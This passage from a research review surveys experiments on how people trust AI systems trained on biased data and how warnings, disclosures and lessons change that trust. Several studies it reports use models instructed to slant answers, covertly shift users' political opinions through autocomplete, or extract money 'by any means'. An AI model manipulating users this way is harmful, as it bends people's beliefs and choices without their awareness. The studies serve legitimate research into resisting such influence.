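| What the system did | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shown | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Classified all four faces correctly | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
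| Got the White faces right and the Black faces wrong | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

When people saw no results, those who found the data highly credible trusted the system 2.25 points more than those who did not. After a biased performance, the difference was only 0.13 points. Good results also partly made up for doubts about the data, as people with little faith in it gave much higher ratings after seeing four correct classifications.

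Affective and behavioural trust followed a different pattern. Among participants who had watched a crowd worker do the labelling, good labels raised behavioural trust by an estimated 2.32 points for those who saw no results and 1.39 points for those who saw a biased performance. The difference between these two estimates was not statistically reliable. Chen and Sundar conclude that people who believe in the data may still trust a system emotionally and want to use it after it has shown racial bias.

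This is a reasonable warning, but the figures don't show that people highly trusted a biased system. The 1.39 points are the difference between people who saw good labels and people who saw bad ones, and behavioural trust averaged 3.06 across the whole experiment, below the middle of the scale. The measures also differ in wording. Statistical screening left only negatively worded questions in the measure of cognitive trust, so it may have captured suspicion better than the other two did.

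Participants were right to care about the labels, because with only two emotions to choose from, labels that are wrong half the time are no better than random guesses. Real datasets are seldom that bad, and Chen and Sundar leave open whether people would accept one with 90 percent of its labels correct. They also had some participants label three faces themselves, but this made no reliable difference to how credible those participants found the data.

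Accurate labels do not rule out dataset bias, however. Every label can be right in a collection where all the happy people are White.

### Signs of racial diversity

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people that Chen ran for her doctoral dissertation and published with Sundar. In her own summary, Chen describes sixteen conditions, which varied whether the interface showed racial diversity in the training data, whether it showed racial diversity in the labellers' backgrounds, whether the system then classified faces with a racial bias, and whether it invited the user's feedback.

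Seeing signs of diversity in either the data or the labellers' backgrounds led people to expect a fairer and more accurate system, and was associated with greater trust. Chen and Sundar attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a diverse dataset makes a system fair.

Asking people for feedback made them feel more in control but did not reliably make them more willing to use a biased system. When the system performed without bias, asking for feedback made people less willing to use it. In Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, Chen says that White users in particular took the request as a sign that the system was less useful.

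Diversity is relevant to fairness because a classifier trained on few Black faces will probably do worse on them. A sign of diversity is informative if it helps people predict how fairly a system will behave. But racial totals can easily raise trust whether or not the system deserves it, as two invented datasets of 1,000 faces illustrate.

| | Balanced dataset | Skewed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| White faces, happy | 250 | 450 |
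| White faces, sad | 250 | 50 |
| Black faces, happy | 250 | 50 |
| Black faces, sad | 250 | 450 |
| Share of faces that are Black | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of calling every White face happy and every Black face sad | 50% | 90% |

Both datasets are half Black and half White, so a display of the racial totals would give users no reason to trust one system more than the other. Yet a classifier could get nine in ten of the faces in the skewed dataset right by looking only at skin colour, and training would push it towards doing so.

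An experiment that showed participants no training data gives stronger evidence of reassurance. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) had 320 people read about AI used to set a prison sentence or plan a customer's meals. Some descriptions promised that information about the training data and the model's accuracy would be available, and others said it would not. The promise raised the average trustworthiness rating from 2.0 to 2.4 on a 4-point scale, one of the largest effects among the seven features they varied.

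Part of that difference may be distrust of secrecy, because no version left the subject out. One participant who read that the information was unavailable wrote that "they are hiding something". The trustworthiness score also included a question on whether the decision maker needed to know more about the model's training, which the promise would naturally affect. But ratings of technical competence, which had no such question, rose by the same 0.4 points. Participants could not have known whether the promised information would be good or bad.

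Taking part in training can be reassuring too. Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021), in *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, asked 35 people to label road images for four supposed driving assistants. For one assistant, participants could draw boxes around whatever they thought important, and 51 percent trusted that one most. They also felt more comfortable with it than with an assistant they had not helped to train, by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave these ratings before using any of the assistants. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that such exercises could help people form accurate mental models, but they measured comfort and confidence, not the accuracy of those models.

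People also draw broad conclusions from information about a system's results. *Knowing how personnel selection algorithms compare with human recruiters* describes three experiments with 1,382 people in all. Participants thought a hiring algorithm was more benevolent, honest and able if they learned that it selected more women or members of racial minorities than human recruiters did. Hiring more women is some evidence of fairness, but it doesn't show that the algorithm picks better workers.

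### A skew that most people missed

Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang then tested whether people notice a skew like the one in the invented dataset. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three experiments with 769 participants in total, again using a mock emotion-recognition system. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the participants and what they saw.

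| Experiment | Participants | Skewed training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several racial groups, mostly White | Happy faces White, sad faces Black |
| 2 | Several racial groups, mostly White | Only White faces, both happy and sad |
| 3 | Equal numbers of Black and White people | Both of the above, and their opposites: happy faces Black and sad faces White, or only Black faces |

The third experiment also had a version in which race and emotion were unrelated. In each experiment, the researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most participants reported no bias after seeing skewed data. They began to notice bias when the system performed badly for Black people and well for White people.

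This seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which a small sample of training data changed trust a great deal. The results probably differ because of what people had to notice. Anyone who sees a smiling face labeled "sad" can tell from that one example that the label is wrong. When a smiling White face is labeled "happy", the label is correct, and people can see the problem only if they compare the face with the others and think about race.

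Participants could also have seen the pattern without thinking that it mattered. Sundar says in an interview with Rogers, in *PSU study*, that people thought the system "was simply doing its job" of telling happy faces from sad ones. Someone who believes that a classifier uses only the mouth and eyes has no reason to worry about skin colour. That person needs an explanation of how a model learns, because pointing out the skew would not be enough. Sundar himself blames the "machine heuristic", the belief that machines are objective and don't make mistakes. He doubts that openness about data will help much while people hold this belief.

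In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than White ones to see bias, especially when all the unhappy faces were Black. Penn State reports that they often noticed the problem only in that case, although data with happy Black faces and sad White ones tie race to emotion just as closely. This suggests that they noticed a negative portrayal of their own group more than the link between race and emotion. Chen, who is Asian, told Elon University that she also often notices bias only after a bad experience, such as a system failing to recognise her face.

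Even biased results left many people unsure whether the system was biased. In the 2023 experiment, people who saw the system fail on both Black faces and succeed on both White ones gave it an average rating of 4.07 for racial bias on the 7-point scale, barely above the middle. Those who saw four correct answers rated it 1.70. Sundar told Rogers that many people dismiss such errors as a one-time failure. Some doubt is reasonable with only four faces, because a system that misread half of all faces, regardless of race, would produce this exact pattern one time in sixteen.

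### Explaining the data in words

A written explanation can tell people about a skew in the training data that they might not spot themselves. In the main early work on this, *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) described a system's training data to users in questions and answers. They first interviewed 17 people. According to Anik's summary, *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, all 17 liked the idea and nine had not known that such systems could be unfair. In a second study, 27 people read explanations for four different systems. Anik and Bunt concluded that the explanations could affect how trustworthy people think a system is and help them judge its fairness.

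Participants in Ashoori and Weisz's experiment read that the system for prison sentences had learned from historical records. With little prompting, many wrote that past sentences were unfair and that the AI would repeat that unfairness. Others expected the AI to be fairer than a judge. People who miss a skew among photographs may still recognise one in a short description, at least when the injustice is well known.

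In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) partly tested what people learn from such explanations by asking 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system. Some read about its training data as a story and others as questions and answers. The format affected which problems people raised and how accurate their criticisms were, so two explanations of the same data may not be equally informative.

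A good explanation of a biased system should make people trust it less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports in its subtitle that better understanding goes with lower trust when charts explain biased models. An explanation that makes every system look more trustworthy fails by this standard. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, propose that explanations carry warnings about their limits and state what they are not meant to do.

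### From photographs to language models

A snapshot like Emotion Reader's would not work for most of a language model's training data, because pretraining text has no labels that a user could check. Chen and Sundar limit their method to systems that learn from labelled examples, and expect it to work best with pictures and clear categories. The example answers and ratings used in later training are something like labels, but people often disagree about which reply is better. Chen and Sundar expect the same difficulty with labels for hate speech.

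The amount of text is another obstacle. Someone who read 300 tokens a minute without stopping would need over 60,000 years to get through ten trillion of them. A random sample can represent a collection of any size, but it has to contain enough of whatever the reader wants to check. For example, Ceron and colleagues found that about 6 percent of the documents in OLMo 3's pretraining text were political, and that left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1. A sample of 20 documents would contain about one political document, which is too few to show a lean. To have a good chance of detecting it, a reader would need about 100 political documents, which would take a sample of roughly 1,700.

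A computer can count documents far faster than a person can, but someone must first decide what to count. A table of the documents' political leanings would not show that the nurses in them are nearly always women. Whoever chooses the table decides which biases users can find, so a company could choose accurate figures that make its data look best.

People probably also take a sign of good data as a sign of a fair system when the system is a language model. The tendency may even be stronger with language models, because users have less chance to check the data themselves. In the survey by Benk and colleagues, people judged fairness partly by how openly a company shares information.

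Judging bias by a system's performance, though, should be harder with a language model. Participants in the face experiments saw Black and White faces side by side, with easily readable expressions. A chatbot user normally sees one reply, without a matching reply for a person of another race to compare it with, and often there is no obvious right answer.

People may also follow biased advice when the bias is large. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models, some of which favored candidates of a particular race. People showed little bias when they had no recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, people's choices matched the AI's about 90 percent of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Some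 may have noticed the bias and resisted a little, but their decisions still reflected most of it.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

A product could show users the training documents that contributed to a particular answer. Researchers call the search for these documents training data attribution. This would suit language models better than showing a sample of all the training data, because a user who asked about nurses would see text about nurses.

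The methods are still unreliable. *DataDignity* (2026) tested whether they could find the document that supplied the crucial fact in a model's answer, including when users disguised the question or asked the model to play a role. An existing method ranked the right document in its top ten 37.3 percent of the time on average. A new method reached 52.2 percent, so a user who read all ten documents would still miss the real source in nearly half of cases. Some of the wrong documents would also look convincing, because a text on the same subject can closely resemble an answer without being its source.

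The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, already shows users some training data through OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights passages in a reply that also appear word for word in that data. A match shows only that the model could have learned the wording there. Bias may also not have a single source. If a model calls a nurse "she", thousands of ordinary sentences probably contributed, each harmless by itself.

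Little is known about how ordinary users would respond to seeing training data. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports that the end-users interviewed did not know what data their systems had learned from. They liked the idea of seeing it, and said their greatest difficulty was knowing how far to trust a system. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) reports interviews with six people and a further study with 31, but all were machine-learning developers. A review of possible uses, *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), calls the effect on users' trust "unclear". People might trust a model more because they can check its answers, or less because checking takes time and reveals errors.

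The closest test with a language model used research papers instead of training data. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a language model to answer questions about scholarly work, once with an ordinary interface and once with one that showed the evidence for each claim. They trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less when they could see the evidence, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on it. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest change. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that displays of training data that change people's trust in a face classifier would also change how they use a language model's answers.

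### What developers disclose

Most leading developers describe their training data only in general terms. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, for example, has listed public web pages, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who allow it, and text that models generated, but it does not give the size of each part. OpenAI's descriptions are similarly broad. A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, publish the data itself.

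The European Union's AI Act requires any company that has put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to do this for older models. The rule also covers models with freely available weights, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce it with fines from August 2026. Since January 2026, California has also required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

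The Commission's template for the EU summary requires companies to name the large public datasets they used to train their models and say whether they also used licensed material, users' data or text from other models. For web pages they collected themselves, they must list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content, though smaller companies may list fewer. They can give the total amount of text as a broad range, such as one billion to ten trillion tokens. The main purpose is to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data exercise their rights.

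Such a summary could answer some of the worries about permission and payment that people express in surveys on data sourcing. It is much less useful for judging bias, because preparing it doesn't require a company to measure how its data portray women or how often they favour one political side, and readers can't work this out from a list of websites. Even leaving out a whole source can have mixed effects on bias, as Yahia and colleagues found with Reddit. The Act does require developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to examine their data for possible biases, but not to show users the data.

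Published data are more informative when researchers can analyse them. Ceron and colleagues could count left-leaning and right-leaning documents only because the makers of OLMo had released its training text. That count would give users specific information about the model's likely slant. Users told only that a company had published a summary would be closer to the participants in Ashoori and Weisz's experiment, who gave higher ratings when they were promised information they never saw.

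## Experiments that warn people of bias or let them see it

Learning that a language model is biased doesn't necessarily reduce its influence on what people believe or decide. In two large experiments, general warnings of bias made no difference to a model's influence. A warning that the training data favoured the other political party did reduce it, but the model's arguments supported views that most academic economists hold, so people who resisted them learned less. Most participants in the face-classifier experiments failed to notice a skew in the training data. Other researchers have avoided that problem by describing the bias to people or showing them one-sided output.

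### A warning before biased pictures

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the combined effect of a warning and a direct encounter with bias in *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*. In August 2024 they recruited 437 US adults, half of them women, from an online panel. Participants first rated two statements about social approval of AI, such as "My social network is generally positive about Generative AI", on a scale from 1 to 5.

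They then spent at least 20 seconds reading an essay about either concerns over gender bias in generative AI or the technology's development in general. Everyone then chose two of six occupations, such as surgeon, engineer and lawyer, and used a mock application to produce four pictures of people in each. Half of the groups got only pictures of men, while the others got two men and two women for each occupation.

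Finally, participants rated their trust in generative AI. The statements they rated were all negative, such as "I think interacting with Generative AI is risky", so agreement counted as distrust. Trust averaged 2.08 out of 5, which left limited room for it to fall.

Guo and colleagues predicted that all-male pictures would lower trust, that the warning would make the drop larger, and that social approval of AI would make it smaller. The data supported none of these predictions. Trust was 0.08 points lower on average with all-male pictures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither the warning nor social approval, considered separately, reliably changed the effect of the pictures.

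They did find a three-way interaction. In a two-way interaction, one thing changes the effect of another, as when a warning changes how people react to the pictures. In a three-way interaction, the change itself depends on something else. Here, whether the warning made the pictures more or less damaging to trust depended on how much people's friends and family approved of AI. The published coefficients give the effect of all-male pictures, compared with balanced ones, as

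0.52 − 0.20*N* − 1.21*W* + 0.40*WN*,

where *N* is social approval from 1 to 5, and *W* is 1 for people who read the warning and 0 for everyone else. For someone with the highest approval and no warning, this comes to 0.52 − 1.00, a loss of 0.48 points. With a warning, it comes to a gain of 0.31. The table shows the estimates that Guo and colleagues report at three levels of approval, from a slightly different analysis.

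| Social approval of AI use | Effect of all-male pictures on trust, no warning | Effect of all-male pictures on trust, after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (1) | +0.36 | −0.49 |
| Middle (3) | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Highest (5) | −0.45 | +0.33 |

Of these six effects, only the loss of 0.45 points is statistically significant. The difference between warned and unwarned people is significant in both the top and bottom rows, but in opposite directions. Among people whose friends disapproved of AI, the warning made the pictures more damaging to trust, as Guo and colleagues had predicted. Among those whose friends strongly approved, seeing bias lowered trust only if nobody had warned them.

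One explanation comes from expectancy violation theory, which holds that people react strongly when something isn't what they expected. Someone whose friends praise AI may expect it to be fair and feel let down by pictures of four male surgeons, while someone who has just read about gender bias has less reason to be surprised. Guo and colleagues also suggest that a critical essay and approving friends give people conflicting messages about AI, which weakens the effect of the pictures.

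The coefficients give little support to another explanation, that the essay had already lowered trust and so left less for the pictures to remove. Among people at the highest level of approval who saw balanced pictures, those who had been warned trusted AI only about 0.09 points less than those who had not.

A single result deserves only modest confidence. The researchers randomly assigned the essays and pictures but could not assign social approval, which they only measured, and people whose social circles approve of AI may differ from others in many ways. The striking figures also come from the ends of the scale. Approval averaged 3.06 with a standard deviation of 1.05, so a score of 5 is nearly two standard deviations above average, and the estimate there assumes that the effect changes in a straight line. At a score of 4, the estimated loss without a warning is only about a quarter of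 a point.

Guo and colleagues had also asked about the three-way interaction without predicting its direction, and they found it after their three specific predictions had failed. With the interaction included, their analysis explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, up from 11 percent. The result would be much more convincing if researchers predicted the same pattern in advance and found it in a second experiment.

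The evidence for an effect on use is weaker still. Among unwarned people with the highest social approval, the estimated effect through lower trust was a 0.10-point drop in willingness to use AI on a 5-point scale, with a plausible range from a drop of 0.24 to a gain of 0.01. The study did not observe what participants later did. The biased output was also all pictures, so the result may not apply to written answers.

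Guo and colleagues recommend that companies acknowledge bias at the start, partly to maintain trust. But the pictures were equally one-sided whether or not people had read the warning. If a warning keeps people trusting a biased tool, it may help the company that makes the tool more than its users.

### A writing assistant described as having values

A description of a model's values can change how much of its text people use. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 76 Americans and 73 Indians to write two short texts. The topics included a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. As participants typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time in grey, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

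Before writing, some participants saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance it gave to family, work and religion. The charts were based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey of values, each asked at least ten times. One group saw the charts straight away. Two others first answered the same questions themselves, and one of these then saw their own answers next to the AI's. A fourth group saw no charts.

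The researchers measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from the AI. It averaged 36 percent for people who saw no charts and 24 percent for those who saw them straight away, which is about a third lower. Reliance was also lower in the other two groups, but not significantly. The researchers report an average reduction of 20 percent, which combines one fairly clear result with two unclear ones. They had expected the comparison with people's own values to reduce reliance most, but it did not.

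Even the clear result is less certain than it looks. The statistical test treated each person's two texts as separate observations, although someone who accepts many suggestions in one text will probably do so in the next. If the shares of suggestions people accepted in their two texts were correlated above about 0.4, the result would no longer meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

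People who saw the charts accepted 7 to 8 percent of the suggestions, about the same as the 9 percent accepted by those who didn't. The group that saw the charts straight away may therefore have had a lower share of AI text mostly because people added more words of their own. Their texts were also less alike than those of people who saw no charts. But in the other two groups that saw charts, the texts were more alike than those of people who saw none, so the benefit seems to depend on details of presentation that nobody yet understands well.

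The charts did not predict the assistant's suggestions well. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues compared the suggestions with the values and found that most were neutral towards those values. Participants were therefore responding more to a description of the AI than to bias in its text. They may still have benefited, because a text about a family recipe is arguably better in the writer's own words. But such a text has no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people became better at choosing which suggestions to accept. It also didn't measure trust.

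### Answers that people consider politically slanted

Other researchers have let people judge whether a model is biased. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven.

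People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI ranked second most slanted, although Musk has often attacked "woke" AI. In a later round of ratings, in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok ranked as the most slanted, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*. Companies have since replaced these models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

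The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. One model's ordinary answer on the death penalty was that abolishing it promotes fairness, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments on both sides and said there was no consensus. According to Harrison, people found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, were more likely to trust them, and were more willing to consider using the model. Interest rose modestly among Republicans.

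This is better evidence than a correlation between seeing bias and distrusting AI, because the researchers themselves changed the answers. But besides changing the slant, the instruction also made the neutral answers cover more arguments and use words such as "complex" and "careful". People may have trusted them because they seemed more thorough.

People may also trust a slanted answer if they share its slant. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments, with 513 people, on reactions to AI-generated content that matches or conflicts with their politics. Those who thought the AI shared their views were more likely to let it use sensitive functions of their phones and to support its use for approving loans. Messer attributes this to people taking agreement as a sign of objectivity.

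Hall's figures fit both findings. Republicans rated right-leaning answers higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated left-leaning answers higher than Republicans did, but both groups rated unslanted answers highest. A person can like balanced answers best and still prefer answers that favor their side to answers that oppose it. In ordinary use, without a balanced version for comparison, people may not think to look for a slant in an answer that agrees with them.

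Perceived slant is also an unreliable guide to whether an answer is right. In February 2024, Gemini declined to choose when a user asked whether Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Hall cites this to argue that neutrality is useful when a question depends on values, but that a model should take a position when the evidence is overwhelming. Someone who trusts only balanced answers could reject a correct one because it favours a side.

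### Biased models that changed people's opinions

People often overlook slanted text when it is offered as help with their own writing. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University published two experiments with more than 2,500 people in total. Participants wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty or voting rights for felons, and some received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. For example, if someone began an answer about the death penalty with "In my view", the AI might suggest "it should be illegal".

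Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who received biased AI suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a 5-point scale. Their opinions shifted even if they used none of the suggested text. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci told PsyPost, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that autocomplete assistants already appear in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

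Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that researchers tried warning people, both before and after they wrote. One warning resembled the notices many chatbots display saying that the program can make mistakes. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman says.

A conversation with a biased chatbot can have similar effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and nobody told participants that it might be biased. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model, and then made a final decision.

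Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. In the other task, participants learned about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Biased models moved opinions more than the neutral one did in five of eight comparisons. The number wasn't higher partly because the neutral model itself moved people in a liberal direction on some subjects, and the liberal model moved them no further.

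Afterwards, 54 percent of those who had talked to a biased model said it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions and budgets had moved about as much as those of people who hadn't noticed. This result is tentative, because the groups were small and participants judged the bias only after the conversation. But that timing might have made recognizing the bias look more protective than it was, since people the model had persuaded would probably be less inclined to call it biased. Even so, Fisher and colleagues found no significant sign that recognizing the bias protected people.

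Fisher and colleagues also asked participants whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. Among Democrats discussing conservative subjects, those who claimed to know more moved less towards conservative positions. Two of the budget results were in the same direction but were not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers propose education about AI as a remedy, though they call this evidence a source of hypotheses. Caution is warranted because participants rated their own knowledge, and other studies have found such ratings to be almost unrelated to test scores. The researchers also describe adding knowledge to their analysis as a control variable, which can show whether the opinions of people who claimed more knowledge moved differently. They would need to test the interaction between knowledge and bias to show that biased models had less effect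 on those people.

Greater knowledge may make people overconfident. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. Requarth argues that a person can reject every bad suggestion and still take from the AI a view of which questions matter.

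Even when people can see a model's political leaning, they don't simply discount what it writes. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave 705 Americans chatbots for checking political headlines. One chatbot drew only on left-leaning news sites and the other only on right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect its side's principles. Coloured badges marked each source's political leaning. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

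The chatbots raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even among people on the opposite political side. Political distance mattered only when a true headline and the chatbot were both distant from a person's own politics, in which case a correct check raised trust a little less. Participants also changed their trust in headlines when the chatbot was wrong or couldn't reach a verdict, so knowing where a chatbot got its information did not prevent over-reliance.

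In most of these experiments, the researchers used instructions to make the model biased. Such bias may be stronger, or easier to notice, than bias that a model picks up from its training data. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment with 1,912 people that examined both kinds of bias in accounts of historical events. Bias from training data needs more tests like this, because a user who asks an ordinary question about history may have no reason to expect a slanted answer.

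### Warnings that name a direction or a motive

The most direct test of a warning about dataset bias is DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. One was that the government should balance its budget in hard times as a household does, and another was that each job taken by an immigrant is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant discussed one of their beliefs for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was told to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

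A quarter of participants saw no information about bias before the conversation. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and are better treated as helpful tools than as final authorities. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the other political side. Republicans read that it leaned left because of mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while Democrats read that it leaned right because of cable news, the social network X and conservative websites. The last group read the same warning, learned about political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him beside a leading politician from the other party.

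Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who had no warning. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the warning that also mentioned Altman. The two warnings reduced the model's effect by 23 and 28 percent, respectively. The difference between them is too small to be reliable, so a few sentences about training data may account for nearly all of the reduction. The general notice had almost no effect.

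Specific warnings reduced the model's influence but did not remove it. Even after the strongest warning, 22 percent of people gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 34 percent of those who received no warning. People who had trusted chatbots more at the start were no less affected by the warnings than others.

Transcripts suggest that the strongest warning worked by making people argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant argued more and which was more dismissive. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest or simply dismissing the arguments. Someone who argues is at least thinking about the answer, but people can use that effort to defend what they already believe.

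In this case, the effort mostly preserved mistaken views, at least by the standards of academic economists. It also had little to do with any real lean in the model. The warnings worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats, even though the two groups read opposite descriptions of the same program's overall lean, which could not both be right. A warning that helped people judge answers would have reduced the model's influence more when it argued for something false. To test for this, researchers would have to give the same warning to people whose chatbot argues for a false claim and to people whose chatbot argues for a true one. The difference matters because, as the earlier arithmetic about blanket distrust suggests, suspicion makes people less accurate when the model is right more often than they are.

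There are three possible explanations for why this warning worked and those in the Cornell experiments failed, and no experiment has yet separated them. First, this warning named the direction of the model's bias, which told people what kind of argument to resist. Second, it portrayed the model as belonging to the other party, which may have provoked resistance whatever the model wrote. Third, an argument from a chatbot is easy to recognise as an attempt to persuade, while a suggested phrase becomes part of the writer's own sentence.

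However, hostility between parties is probably not essential. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 people in the United Kingdom all talked with the same chatbot, based on GPT-5.6, which argued for a given side of an issue. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect. The text lessons in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also helped people resist, and they included the point that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate. Both the warning and the lessons tell people about a motive, unlike a statement that AI "may be biased".

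Still, what a machine tells people can affect them even when they know it has no basis for saying it. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which people played a guessing game and a computer praised them. Some were told repeatedly that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played. Even so, they felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought the computer was more competent, compared with people who got neutral feedback.

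### Differences between trust, use and influence

DiGiuseppe and Robison measured stated trust, willingness to use AI, and influence in the same people, so their results show how far these can diverge. The table gives the effects of the strongest warning in standard deviations, compared with no warning.

| What participants reported after the conversation | Kind of measure | Effect of the warning |
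|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the mistaken belief | Influence | +0.22 |
| How persuasive the model had been | Perceived influence | −0.31 |
| Willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions | Intended use | −0.20 |
| Trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information | Trust | −0.10 |

All four changes are statistically significant. The first is positive because people who resist the model keep more of their mistaken belief. The effect on trust was the smallest, about half the size of the effect on belief. A survey that measured only trust would have made the warning look minor, even though the warning removed more than a quarter of the model's influence. Part of the difference may be because participants rated their trust in chatbots in general but discussed only one subject with one chatbot. They also reported what they would be willing to do, and the researchers did not check whether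 they later used AI less.

People may also distrust an AI and still be influenced by it. In the experiments by He and colleagues, even a chatbot from the other political side changed how much people trusted a headline. A user may read an answer with suspicion and later remember its argument but forget the source. In the Cornell experiments, even people who used none of the AI's words moved towards its position, so counting the suggestions they accepted would have shown no reliance on it.

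People can also use a model less without being less influenced by it, because they often use it for tasks in which its opinions don't matter. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT to draft emails after reading about biased data relies on it less, but may still believe what it says about rent control. Another person may use it all day for translation and never ask it about politics. Neither person's hours of use would show how much the model's bias affects what they believe.

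## Experiments that teach people how language models work

Short lessons about language models can make people harder to persuade, but there is little evidence that they make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some lessons also lower trust, though this doesn't seem to be why people's behaviour changes. Most lessons take 15 minutes or less, and researchers have usually tested people straight afterwards.

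### Playing a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a game in which the player acts as a language model going through training. In the pretraining stage, players choose the next token from several candidates. In supervised fine-tuning, they answer questions by imitating example answers. In the last stage, they pick which of two acceptable replies a reward model would score higher. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the penalty for a poor prediction. Each question ends with a short explanation of an idea, such as why models make things up.

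In December 2025, 141 American adults played the game, which took about 15 minutes, and 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three GPT-4o agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, and the third helped the person book a hotel in New York while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel. Participants knew that nobody would take their money, but the researchers told them to act as if the situation were real.

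On a ten-statement scale with a maximum of 70 points, players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2, compared with 51.4 for people who watched the video. Self-ratings were only weakly related to test scores in other studies, so this mainly shows that players felt better informed.

The players were also less likely than the video group to do what the agent wanted. The odds ratio was 0.58, so their odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower. The relative difference in the number of people persuaded is smaller than that. If half of the video group had given in, for example, the ratio would correspond to about 37 percent of the players. The plausible range for the ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, which only just excludes the possibility that the game had no effect.

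### Why trust does not explain the result

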